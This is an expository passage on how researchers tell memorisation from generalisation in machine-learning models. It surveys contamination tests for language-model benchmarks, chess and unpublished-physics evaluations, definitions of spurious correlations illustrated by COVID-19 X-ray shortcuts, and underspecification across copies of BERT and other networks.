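Feldman had predicted that storing odd examples would help. He reasoned that a class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, which differ in species, angle and lighting. The distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds are common and a great many are rare. In a training set of n examples, some of the rare kinds will appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all pictures, it has a fair chance of appearing again, and a network that has stored the one example can then classify the next one correctly. If the kind is far rarer, storing the example gains almost nothing. A single example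 is not enough to determine which case applies, so the learner does best to store all the one-off examples, including some with wrong labels, because otherwise it would miss the useful ones.

Feldman proves this for a simplified model of learning. In one calculation, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

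To test whether real networks work this way, Feldman and Zhang searched ImageNet for cases where including a memorised image in the training set made networks much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. They found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images, and in most pairs the two images looked alike. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, although it involved only about 3% of the test images.

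Feldman also cites differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the finished network. A network trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained normally. Private training also adds random noise, which may account for some of the gap.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can make a model worse if many of the labels are wrong. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea and argues that a model can combine what it has memorised from several rare examples to handle new combinations of them.

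A network can memorise an example and also generalise from it. For instance, storing its only training photograph of a rare heron may help it recognise the species in a new one. Memorisation is therefore not necessarily a fault, but it becomes a problem when the test contains the memorised examples.

### Text that is merely common

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers train it on so much text that they cannot retrain it for every passage someone wants to check. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied a version of Feldman's score to text by comparing how well models trained with and without a passage predicted it. But GPT-3, released a year earlier, was orders of magnitude larger than these models and was trained on orders of magnitude more text.

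Testers of finished models have often used a simpler rule instead. They give the model the opening of a passage from its training data, and if the model is likely to continue it word for word, they count the passage as memorised. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, point out a flaw in this. A model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name, whether or not it has ever seen the sentence. Their method corrects for this:

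1. Split a training passage into an opening p and a continuation s.
2. Compute P(s | p), the probability that the model continues p with s. This is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token of s in turn.
3. Give the model 5,000 other openings, drawn at random from the training data, and average the probability of s after each one. This estimates P(s), how likely the model is to produce s in general.
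4. Count the passage as memorised only if P(s | p) is above a threshold m and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is above a threshold n.

Suppose the model gives the correct continuation a probability of 3% after the opening. If the continuation has an average probability of 1% after other openings, the ratio is 3, and the opening made little difference. If the average is 0.001%, the ratio is 3,000, and the model has connected this continuation with this opening. Among the passages tested, one ending in "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, and one ending in "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

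To check the method, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model without each of 50 Wikipedia passages in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the score from retraining. They then applied the method to larger models from the Llama and OPT families. In the largest of these, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the simpler rule counted as memorised were merely common.

The exact share depends on the threshold n, which they set using text they knew was easy to predict. The method also requires the model's probabilities and a sample of its training data, and they have not adapted it to models trained further as chatbots. Still, a correction of this size means word-for-word reproduction alone is poor evidence of memorisation.

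Feldman's score can miss memorisation when the training data contains near-copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research suggesting that a language model can piece together a passage from many partly overlapping versions. If fifty websites carry the same exam question, removing one copy from the training data will hardly change the model's answer, so Feldman's score for that copy would be close to zero even if the model had memorised the answer from the other forty-nine. To detect this memorisation with the score, researchers have to leave out all the copies together.

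### Small rewordings

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Many testers look for it by rewording questions. They expect a model that has memorised the original to fail suddenly, and a model that understands the problem to get worse gradually or not at all.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this idea on eight models that write and analyse computer code, with 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For problems stated in English, they had another program produce five rewordings, each further from the original. For problems stated in code, they gave random new names to more and more of the variables, which does not affect what the code does. They collected several answers to each version and computed

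sensitivity = the largest value of (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁)

where mⱼ is the model's average performance at level j of rewording. Suppose that a model solves a problem 90%, 88%, 35% and 33% of the time as the changes increase. Its sensitivity is 0.53, the size of the sudden drop. A model that goes from 90% to 80%, 70% and 60% has a sensitivity of only 0.10, although it loses 30 points overall.

StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark, far higher than the other models. Its developers had included APPS in its training data, so the test seems to have worked in this case. But they had also included the CodeContest benchmark, and StarCoder showed no comparable sensitivity on it.

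Sensitivity was low on two public benchmarks that many researchers suspected of contamination. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have generalised. They also admit that a model trained on a problem very many times may still solve it after small changes, yet fail on a different problem. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model that is weak on the subject may also fail when the wording changes. And a model that fails every version of a problem has a sensitivity of zero. The measure is useful for picking out suspicious cases such as StarCoder on APPS, but a low score doesn't rule out contamination.

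### Filling in the blanks

Another test checks whether a model can reproduce the text of a benchmark question, rather than answer it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In one version, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to write out the missing text. In another, they hid a long word in the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model supplied the exact word or at least half of the missing option.

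By this standard, 72.5% of the questions were contaminated on average. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate close to zero, which assumes that the model picks a word at random from its vocabulary. This is the wrong comparison because a model can use context to guess the missing text. Anyone can fill the gap in "water boils at 100 degrees ____ at sea level" without having seen the sentence, and if the other options are 2, 4 and 8, 16 is a reasonable guess. A fairer baseline would be the same models' success at filling gaps in newly written questions. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases. This is better evidence because it is harder to do from context, but it also needs a baseline.

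Their web search gave a much lower figure. For 13.8% of the questions, they found both much of the wording and the correct answer online. That doesn't prove that any model trained on those pages, and the search would miss reworded copies.

They also reworded 100 other MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the new version described the people and things in the question instead of naming them. Results varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points on the simple rewordings, while GPT-4o, which had written them, gained 8.9. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly. This looks more like an error in extracting its answers than evidence about its memory. With about 100 questions per model, the average drop is suggestive at best.

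### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

All these tests depend on guesses about what was in the training data. In chess, a tester can make a much better guess, because databases record how often players have reached a position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The less familiar ones came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarding any result that was in the database. The unfamiliar ones came from placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

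Each model received a written description of the position and had to name the best move. A chess program then measured how much the move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000. The table gives the results for two models at their lowest reasoning setting.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss |
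|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| Random moves from the start | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

The average loss is hard to interpret, because positions with scattered pieces may simply be more difficult. Illegal moves are more informative, as Pleiss and colleagues argue, because the rules are the same in every position. A model that applied the rules would be unlikely to break them more often when the pieces are in odd places. In a well-known opening, a model can play legally just by repeating moves that were common in its training data, so legal play there does not show that it applies the rules.

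Part of the effect may come from how the answers were written. The researchers counted moves in invalid notation as illegal, and 14.4% of Claude's answers across the whole study had invalid notation. They also had no human players for comparison.

With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5's average loss in the unfamiliar positions fell by 65%, to 299. That was still about 25 times its loss in familiar positions, even though it wrote about 17,000 tokens per unfamiliar position and about 3,400 per familiar one.

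Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the weakness may extend beyond chess. As evidence that language models generalise poorly, they mention that the leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, when it came out. That example is now out of date, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 99.9%. The chess result fairly describes models that answer with little reasoning, but it is weak evidence of what the newest models can do when they reason at length.

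### Newly written questions

The simplest defence against contamination is to write a new test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of primary-school word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems without AI help and called the new set GSM1k. A harder test would also have lowered scores, so they matched the two sets for number of steps and size of answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

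Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. But the relation was only moderate, and the researchers think some developers may instead have trained on similar problems or chosen the model version that did best on GSM8k. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so a contaminated score doesn't prove that a model can only repeat memorised answers.

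Another benchmark from 2024, GSM-Symbolic, put new names and numbers into GSM8k problems. Testers can generate as many questions as they want this way, but they are all variations on the same problems.

Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8k by June 2024, and in 2026 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, which is research-level mathematics. Concern about contamination has moved to harder subjects. When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, it added a new set of flaws from June to August 2026 because the model might have seen the older ones in training.

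### Problems without a published answer

A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has written down. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to meeting this condition with 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A leading expert could typically solve one within about a day. Many are variations on published work in which a small change leads to an answer that nobody could guess from the old one. For instance, one problem takes a black hole calculation from a paper that used five dimensions and asks for the result in four.

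GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. On the black-hole problem, two weaker models found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the mistake we would expect from a model that copies. Without web search, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. The researchers had not supplied the formulas that many of the problems depend on, so they conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

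The researchers cannot exclude leaks, because some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. But leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for Astra's score. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers as wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found that Astra was right and the specialists' own solutions contained the errors. A model that had stored the leaked solutions would have repeated those errors.

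The score is less precise than it looks. The researchers ran each model only once, and a test of 50 problems has a margin of up to 19 percentage points by the formula for the held-out guarantee. The problems also came largely from people the organisers knew, so they were not a random sample of physics.

Unsolved problems are an even stricter test, provided they really are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in existing papers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The problems were listed as open only because Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the list, did not know of those papers.

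Later results do not have this weakness. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI released the solution in September 2026 with a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had looked for a solution for decades without finding one, so there was none for a model to memorise.

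Success of this kind rules out a stored answer, but the model may still have used stored methods, and the physics results suggest that models rely on a great many of them. These successes also don't show how often a model fails, because people announce the problems that AI has solved and rarely report its failed attempts.

A checked proof is correct however the model found it, so mathematicians can rely on it without understanding the model. They only have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE notes. An X-ray diagnosis can't be checked this way. A hospital can test a model on X-rays taken yesterday, which cannot have been in its training data, but the model may still get them right by reading the metal marker in the corner.

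## What makes a pattern spurious

Most people would call the metal marker on an X-ray a spurious pattern, because it predicts pneumonia for reasons unrelated to the lungs. Researchers use "spurious" for several faults and usually leave it undefined. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that 44% of the machine-learning papers in its sample objected to correlations that fail to generalise, 36% to correlations irrelevant to the task, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones that a person would not use. Some papers gave more than one reason. Even a formal definition can combine different problems. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, counts a correlation as spurious if it is a coincidence or if some outside factor explains it, and a test that detects one of these problems can miss the other.

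The word has at least four meanings.

### A coincidence in a small sample

A correlation can arise by chance in the examples someone collects. In that case, the feature A and the label Y are independent in the distribution, so P(Y | A) = P(Y), but correlated in the sample.

Suppose a researcher has ten X-rays, and a network can respond to 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features that behave like coin tosses. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten diagnoses, so about ten of them will. Testing on held-out X-rays reveals these features, because each has only an even chance of matching the next diagnosis.

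It is also possible to correct for chance before training anything. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for shortcuts in datasets of encrypted internet traffic, which people use to train models that recognise apps or malware. They score each feature by its adjusted mutual information with the label:

AMI = ( I(A; Y) − E[I] ) / ( max{H(A), H(Y)} − E[I] )

I(A; Y) measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label, H is the uncertainty in each alone, and E[I] is the average of I when the labels are shuffled at random. For example, if every patient has a different number, that number determines every diagnosis in the sample, so I is as high as it can be. The number would still determine every diagnosis after any shuffle, so E[I] is just as high and the score is zero.

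### A relation that changes between sources

The marker is no accident if one hospital puts it on every image, and more X-rays from that hospital will only confirm the correlation. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. To make this testable, they compare separate sources of data, such as different hospitals, countries or years. Let Φ(X) be a feature computed from the input X. Its relation to the label is invariant if, for any two sources e and e′ and any value h that occurs in both,

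E_e[ Y | Φ(X) = h ] = E_e′[ Y | Φ(X) = h ]

where E_e is the average in source e. If Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, each side is the share of sick patients among those with that feature value. If the shares differ, the pattern is spurious in this sense.

The idea comes from a method for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proved for a standard type of causal model that the direct causes of Y have an invariant relation to it, provided that whatever differs between the sources does not act on Y itself. Their method works backwards from this:

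1. Take every possible subset of the features.
2. Check whether the relation between that subset and Y is the same in all sources.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

If the sources don't differ, any subset can pass, even the empty one, and no feature survives step 3. Comparing ten hospitals that all use the marker in the same way would reveal nothing about the marker.

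### A stable relation that is not causal

A falling barometer precedes storms in every country, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm, because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. If A is the barometer reading and Y is whether a storm follows, then P(Y | A = a) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(A = a)) equals P(Y), where "do" means that someone sets the reading to a instead of just observing it.

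A sailor can rely on a barometer to forecast storms even though it doesn't cause them. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept that a good record can justify belief in a model's predictions. They argue that it cannot justify claims about causes or mechanisms, which need other evidence, such as experiments on the phenomenon itself. This kind of spuriousness matters to someone who wants to intervene or explain, but much less to someone who only wants a forecast.

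### A feature the designers did not intend

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Some rules that fit the training data also pass a held-out test, and some of those also work on out-of-distribution examples, as the designers intended. A shortcut passes the held-out test but fails on the out-of-distribution examples. If f is the model's rule, f* the intended one, D the training distribution and D′ a different one, then for a shortcut the loss L_D(f) is low and L_D′(f) is high, although L_D′(f*) is low.

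Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that tells stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fitted the training data: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No one could tell from the data alone which rule the designers wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

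They also distinguish spurious patterns from shortcuts. A spurious pattern is present in the data whether or not any model uses it, and it becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it.

### Networks that read the labels on X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt a typical one and trained it separately on two datasets.

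| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Source of negative X-rays | 112,120 images from one US hospital | 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia, Spain |
| Source of positive X-rays | 408 images from scientific papers and websites | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the same region |
| AUC on held-out images from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

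In both datasets, the positive images came from a different collection than almost all the negative ones, so any consistent difference between the collections helped to predict the diagnosis. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network trained on Dataset I lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on X-rays from new hospitals. The drop was larger for Dataset II, which DeGrave and colleagues had expected to be safer because its images came from one region. The drop did not shrink when they used simpler models, or when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

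To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made maps of the pixels that most affected the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the edges of the image or the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. These markers had a different style in each collection.

They then exchanged the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative image, the network's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID-19 to about 50%. For the positive image, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, or from 99.995% to 98.8%. Pasting anything foreign into an image might disturb a network, so as a control they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, only four of the random patches raised the output for the negative image more than the marker did, and none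 lowered the output for the positive image as much.

This is good evidence that the marker mattered, although the figures come from a single pair of images. The positive X-ray also kept a very high score without its marker, so the network must have been using other features too. One was probably the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the output from −11.24 to −4.77. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings and can't be cropped out, can also act as shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, Janizek says that working on the data had a large effect, while changing the network's design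 had little.

Even the accuracy that remained at new hospitals may not all come from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back or from back to front, almost as well in one dataset as in the other. They suggest that both could be shortcuts that still work elsewhere. Their description of the collections supports this for sex but not for direction. In both datasets, the share of women was about eight percentage points lower in the COVID-19 collection than in the other collection. Front-to-back images were rarer in the COVID-19 collection of Dataset I (26%, against 40%) but far more common in that of Dataset II (58%, against 5%). A network that relied on direction could therefore be misled at a new hospital even if it identified the direction perfectly.

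### Why the marker wins a held-out test

An example shows why the usual test did not detect this. Suppose half of all patients are sick. A true sign of the disease matches the correct diagnosis 85% of the time at every hospital, while a marker matches it 95% of the time at the training hospitals and 50% elsewhere.

| Rule | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 85% | 85% |
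| Follow the marker | 95% | 50% |

The held-out X-rays come from the training hospitals, so relying on the marker gives a ten-point advantage. With 10,000 X-rays, the margin of error is 1.4 points, so luck can't explain the advantage. The test result is correct, but only for those hospitals.

If the errors of the marker and the sign are independent, the most accurate rule at the training hospitals is to follow the marker and ignore the sign. The marker is right and the sign wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%, so the marker is right 77% of the time when they disagree. A network that follows this rule would give the same yes-or-no answers whether it detects the sign perfectly or has never learned it, and in both cases it would be right half the time elsewhere.

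Arjovsky and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green, so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. With ordinary training, the network was 87.4% accurate on the training sources and 17.1% accurate on the test.

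Their own method uses the difference between the two training sources. It minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

Here Φ is the network's output, R_e is the risk in source e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Multiplying the output by w makes the network more or less confident. The penalty is zero only if no small change in confidence would reduce the risk in any source. If a network relies on colour, the correct odds are 4 to 1 in one source and 9 to 1 in the other, so no single level of confidence suits both. If it relies on shape, the correct odds are 3 to 1 everywhere. With this penalty, the network reached 70.8% accuracy on the training sources and 66.9% on the test, not far below the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey digits.

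*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the method needs data in which the spurious relation varies between the training sources while the real one stays fixed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which the method selects an invariant rule that does worse on new sources. The method could hardly have helped with the COVID-19 networks, because almost every collection contained only one diagnosis and researchers couldn't have compared how well the marker predicted the disease in each.

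### Why training picks the easy feature

In the hospital example, the model learns the marker because it is a more accurate predictor. But the network trained on stars and moons learned location even though shape and size fitted the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such outcomes to inductive bias, which depends on the network's design, its training data, the loss function and how the weights are adjusted.

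Training changes the weights in small steps, and a feature that takes little computation starts to lower the loss early. Once nearly all the answers are correct, little loss remains, so the weight changes become tiny and the network may never learn a harder feature such as shape. The most common loss function for classification makes networks more likely to stop at the first simple predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues add that spurious features are often the simpler ones. A large patch of green, for instance, is easier to detect than the outline of a cow.

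More data helps only if it is varied enough. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that an easy feature may stop being sufficient as the dataset grows, so the network has to use more complicated ones. This does not happen if all the pictures have similar backgrounds.

Which feature is easy to learn also depends on the model. The network that learned the location of the stars had connections from every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut.

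Recent experiments measured this preference in a small language model. Researchers trained it to separate two classes of text that differed in two features, such as Spanish passages with computer code and English passages without it, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted them by language, although sorting by code would have fitted the training data just as well. The researchers did the same for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength score, much like a chess rating. In 92.4% of pairs, scores calculated without that pair correctly predicted which feature the model would use.

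Language was among the strongest features. Whether a passage contained false claims or harmful advice was among the weakest, so a lie detector trained on lies that also differ in style may detect style instead. Naming the intended feature in the prompt during training usually made the model rely on it more. The ranking was quite different for another kind of classifier, which suggests that a feature's strength does not depend only on the text. AI agents did much of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the rank of any one feature.

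### Where the definitions disagree

The COVID-19 study provides four features for comparing the definitions. Each reflects a consistent difference between large groups of images or patients, so none is a coincidence in a small sample.

| Feature | Does its relation to the disease change between sources? | Is it a cause of the disease? | Did the designers intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the lung | Yes, if the share of sick patients changes | No | Yes |
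| Laterality marker | Yes | No | No |
| Direction of the X-rays | Yes, it reverses | No | No |
| Patient's sex | Hardly | Possibly | Probably not |

The definitions agree about the marker but disagree about the shadow, which is what a radiologist looks for. The shadow is an effect of the disease, and erasing it from the image would not cure the patient, so a strictly causal definition makes it spurious. It can also fail the invariance definition. Suppose the true sign in the hospital example is used at a new hospital where only 10% of patients are sick. Of every 1,000 patients, 85 are sick and have the sign, and 135 are healthy but appear to have it. Only 39% of patients who appear to have the sign are then sick, compared with 85% at the old hospitals, even though the sign appears at the same rates among sick and healthy patients as before. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the relation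 often changes in this way when the feature is an effect of the label.

One fix is to use the share of sick patients who show the sign, which is 85% at both hospitals. Another is to accept any feature that the disease causes. But this would also accept the direction of the X-rays, because hospitals often take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand.

Wang and colleagues combine several definitions, treating a feature as a potential shortcut if it predicts the label strongly, has no plausible causal link to it, and behaves differently across datasets. Requiring all three avoids some false alarms but misses a proxy that holds in every dataset available for testing. The definition also depends on what experts find plausible, and a model may use a real sign of disease that no radiologist knows about.

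A pattern can also be stable and still be spurious. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool developed by Amazon that learned from past decisions to prefer men. If employers everywhere had made similar decisions, the pattern would have predicted them everywhere, but it would still have been the wrong pattern for finding good candidates. Likewise, a network meant to assess a patient's lungs should not rely on the patient's sex, but a doctor estimating the patient's overall risk would want to know it.

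A pattern is therefore spurious only relative to a purpose and a range of settings. In the hospital example, the marker gives more correct diagnoses than the sign when fewer than 22% of patients come from other hospitals, and the sign gives more when the share is larger. Even at the training hospitals, accuracy may be the wrong aim. If staff attach the marker because they already suspect pneumonia, the output of a model that relies on it only reflects their suspicion.

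## Why models with equal test results can follow different rules

The COVID-19 networks did badly at new hospitals, a sign that they relied on shortcuts. Oh and Jin argue that a model could rely on a spurious pattern and still do well at every new hospital, no matter how many tested it.

### The argument from identical records

The argument concerns validation tests, in which someone collects cases, runs the model on them and compares its outputs with the correct answers.

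1. The result depends only on the cases, the outputs and the correct answers.
2. Testers can use only the cases they are able to collect.
3. Suppose features A and B have the same value in every one of those cases. A model that applies some rule to A then gives exactly the same outputs as a model that applies that rule to B.
4. The two models therefore have identical test records, and any score computed from the records is the same for both.
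5. So no validation test can show which feature a model uses.

A larger test doesn't distinguish the models, because it only measures their shared score more precisely. Testing at another hospital distinguishes them only if A and B disagree there, in which case the model that uses the wrong one makes mistakes and the testers notice. Otherwise the models' records are still identical. Each new hospital can therefore expose only the proxies that fail there.

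Oh and Jin apply this to three cases. The marker on the COVID-19 X-rays is the easiest to detect, because its relation to the disease did not hold at other hospitals.

The patient's position could be harder to detect by testing. Part of it follows from the direction of the X-rays, which was related to the disease in opposite ways in the two datasets. But Oh and Jin say the rest was related to the diagnosis in the same way in both. If this were true at every hospital where the network could be tested, it could diagnose patients by their posture and pass every time. Two datasets are weak evidence that any real proxy is this stable, so the example is best read as hypothetical.

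In the remaining case, the model is right about every possible input and there is no spurious feature, but the model works quite differently from the thing it predicts. For example, one program might forecast tides by simulating the pull of the Moon and Sun on the sea, and another by adding up a few dozen regular waves fitted to old records. If both were always right, their forecasts would be identical, but only the simulation would resemble what causes the tides. A scientist who studied the simulation would form true beliefs about the cause. But by Oh and Jin's argument this would be luck, because her evidence would have been just as good if she had studied the other program.

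### A hundred copies of one model

Experiments have mostly found something weaker than identical records: models with nearly equal scores that follow different rules.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies trained on examples from a collection called MNLI, and they differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

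In MNLI, a sentence that shares most of its words with the other sentence in its pair usually follows from it, so a model can do fairly well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. HANS is a set of sentence pairs, and this rule gives the wrong answer on many of them. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on MNLI and on four kinds of misleading pair, where guessing would give 50%.

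| Test | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Sentence with an added phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The whole range of MNLI scores is narrower than the margin of error for a test of 9,815 examples, so nobody could have used the scores to pick out the better copies.

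McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many sets of weights with equally low loss, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It reports that the copies that did relatively well on the shared-word pairs used grammar, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The two groups also lie in separate regions of the loss landscape, which describes how the loss changes with the weights.

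Short training may explain some of the failure. McCoy and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that HANS scores improve markedly after more than ten.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat such results as examples of a general problem called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other kinds of data.

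Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network involved. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Here N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the rate at which an infected person passes it on, and D is the average number of days someone is infectious. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate only this difference from early case counts. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts less than 5%.

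An epidemiologist can settle the matter by finding out how long patients are infectious, because D has a meaning outside the model. The weights of a neural network have no such meaning, so D'Amour and colleagues study how networks behave. They train copies that differ in an arbitrary choice, usually the random initialisation, and check that the copies do about equally well on held-out data. Then they run "stress tests", which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness, and see whether the copies' results differ more than chance would explain.

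| Task | Copies | Held-out data | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 83.4% to 84.4% accuracy | HANS scores almost unrelated to held-out scores (rank correlation 0.07) |
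| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job of 0.3 to 0.7 |

They also tested 15 networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. The time of a blood test depends partly on ward routines, so a network that relies on it may fail at a hospital with different routines. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, the networks did worse, some by much more than others. A network trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test, so the times were not necessary for good results there.

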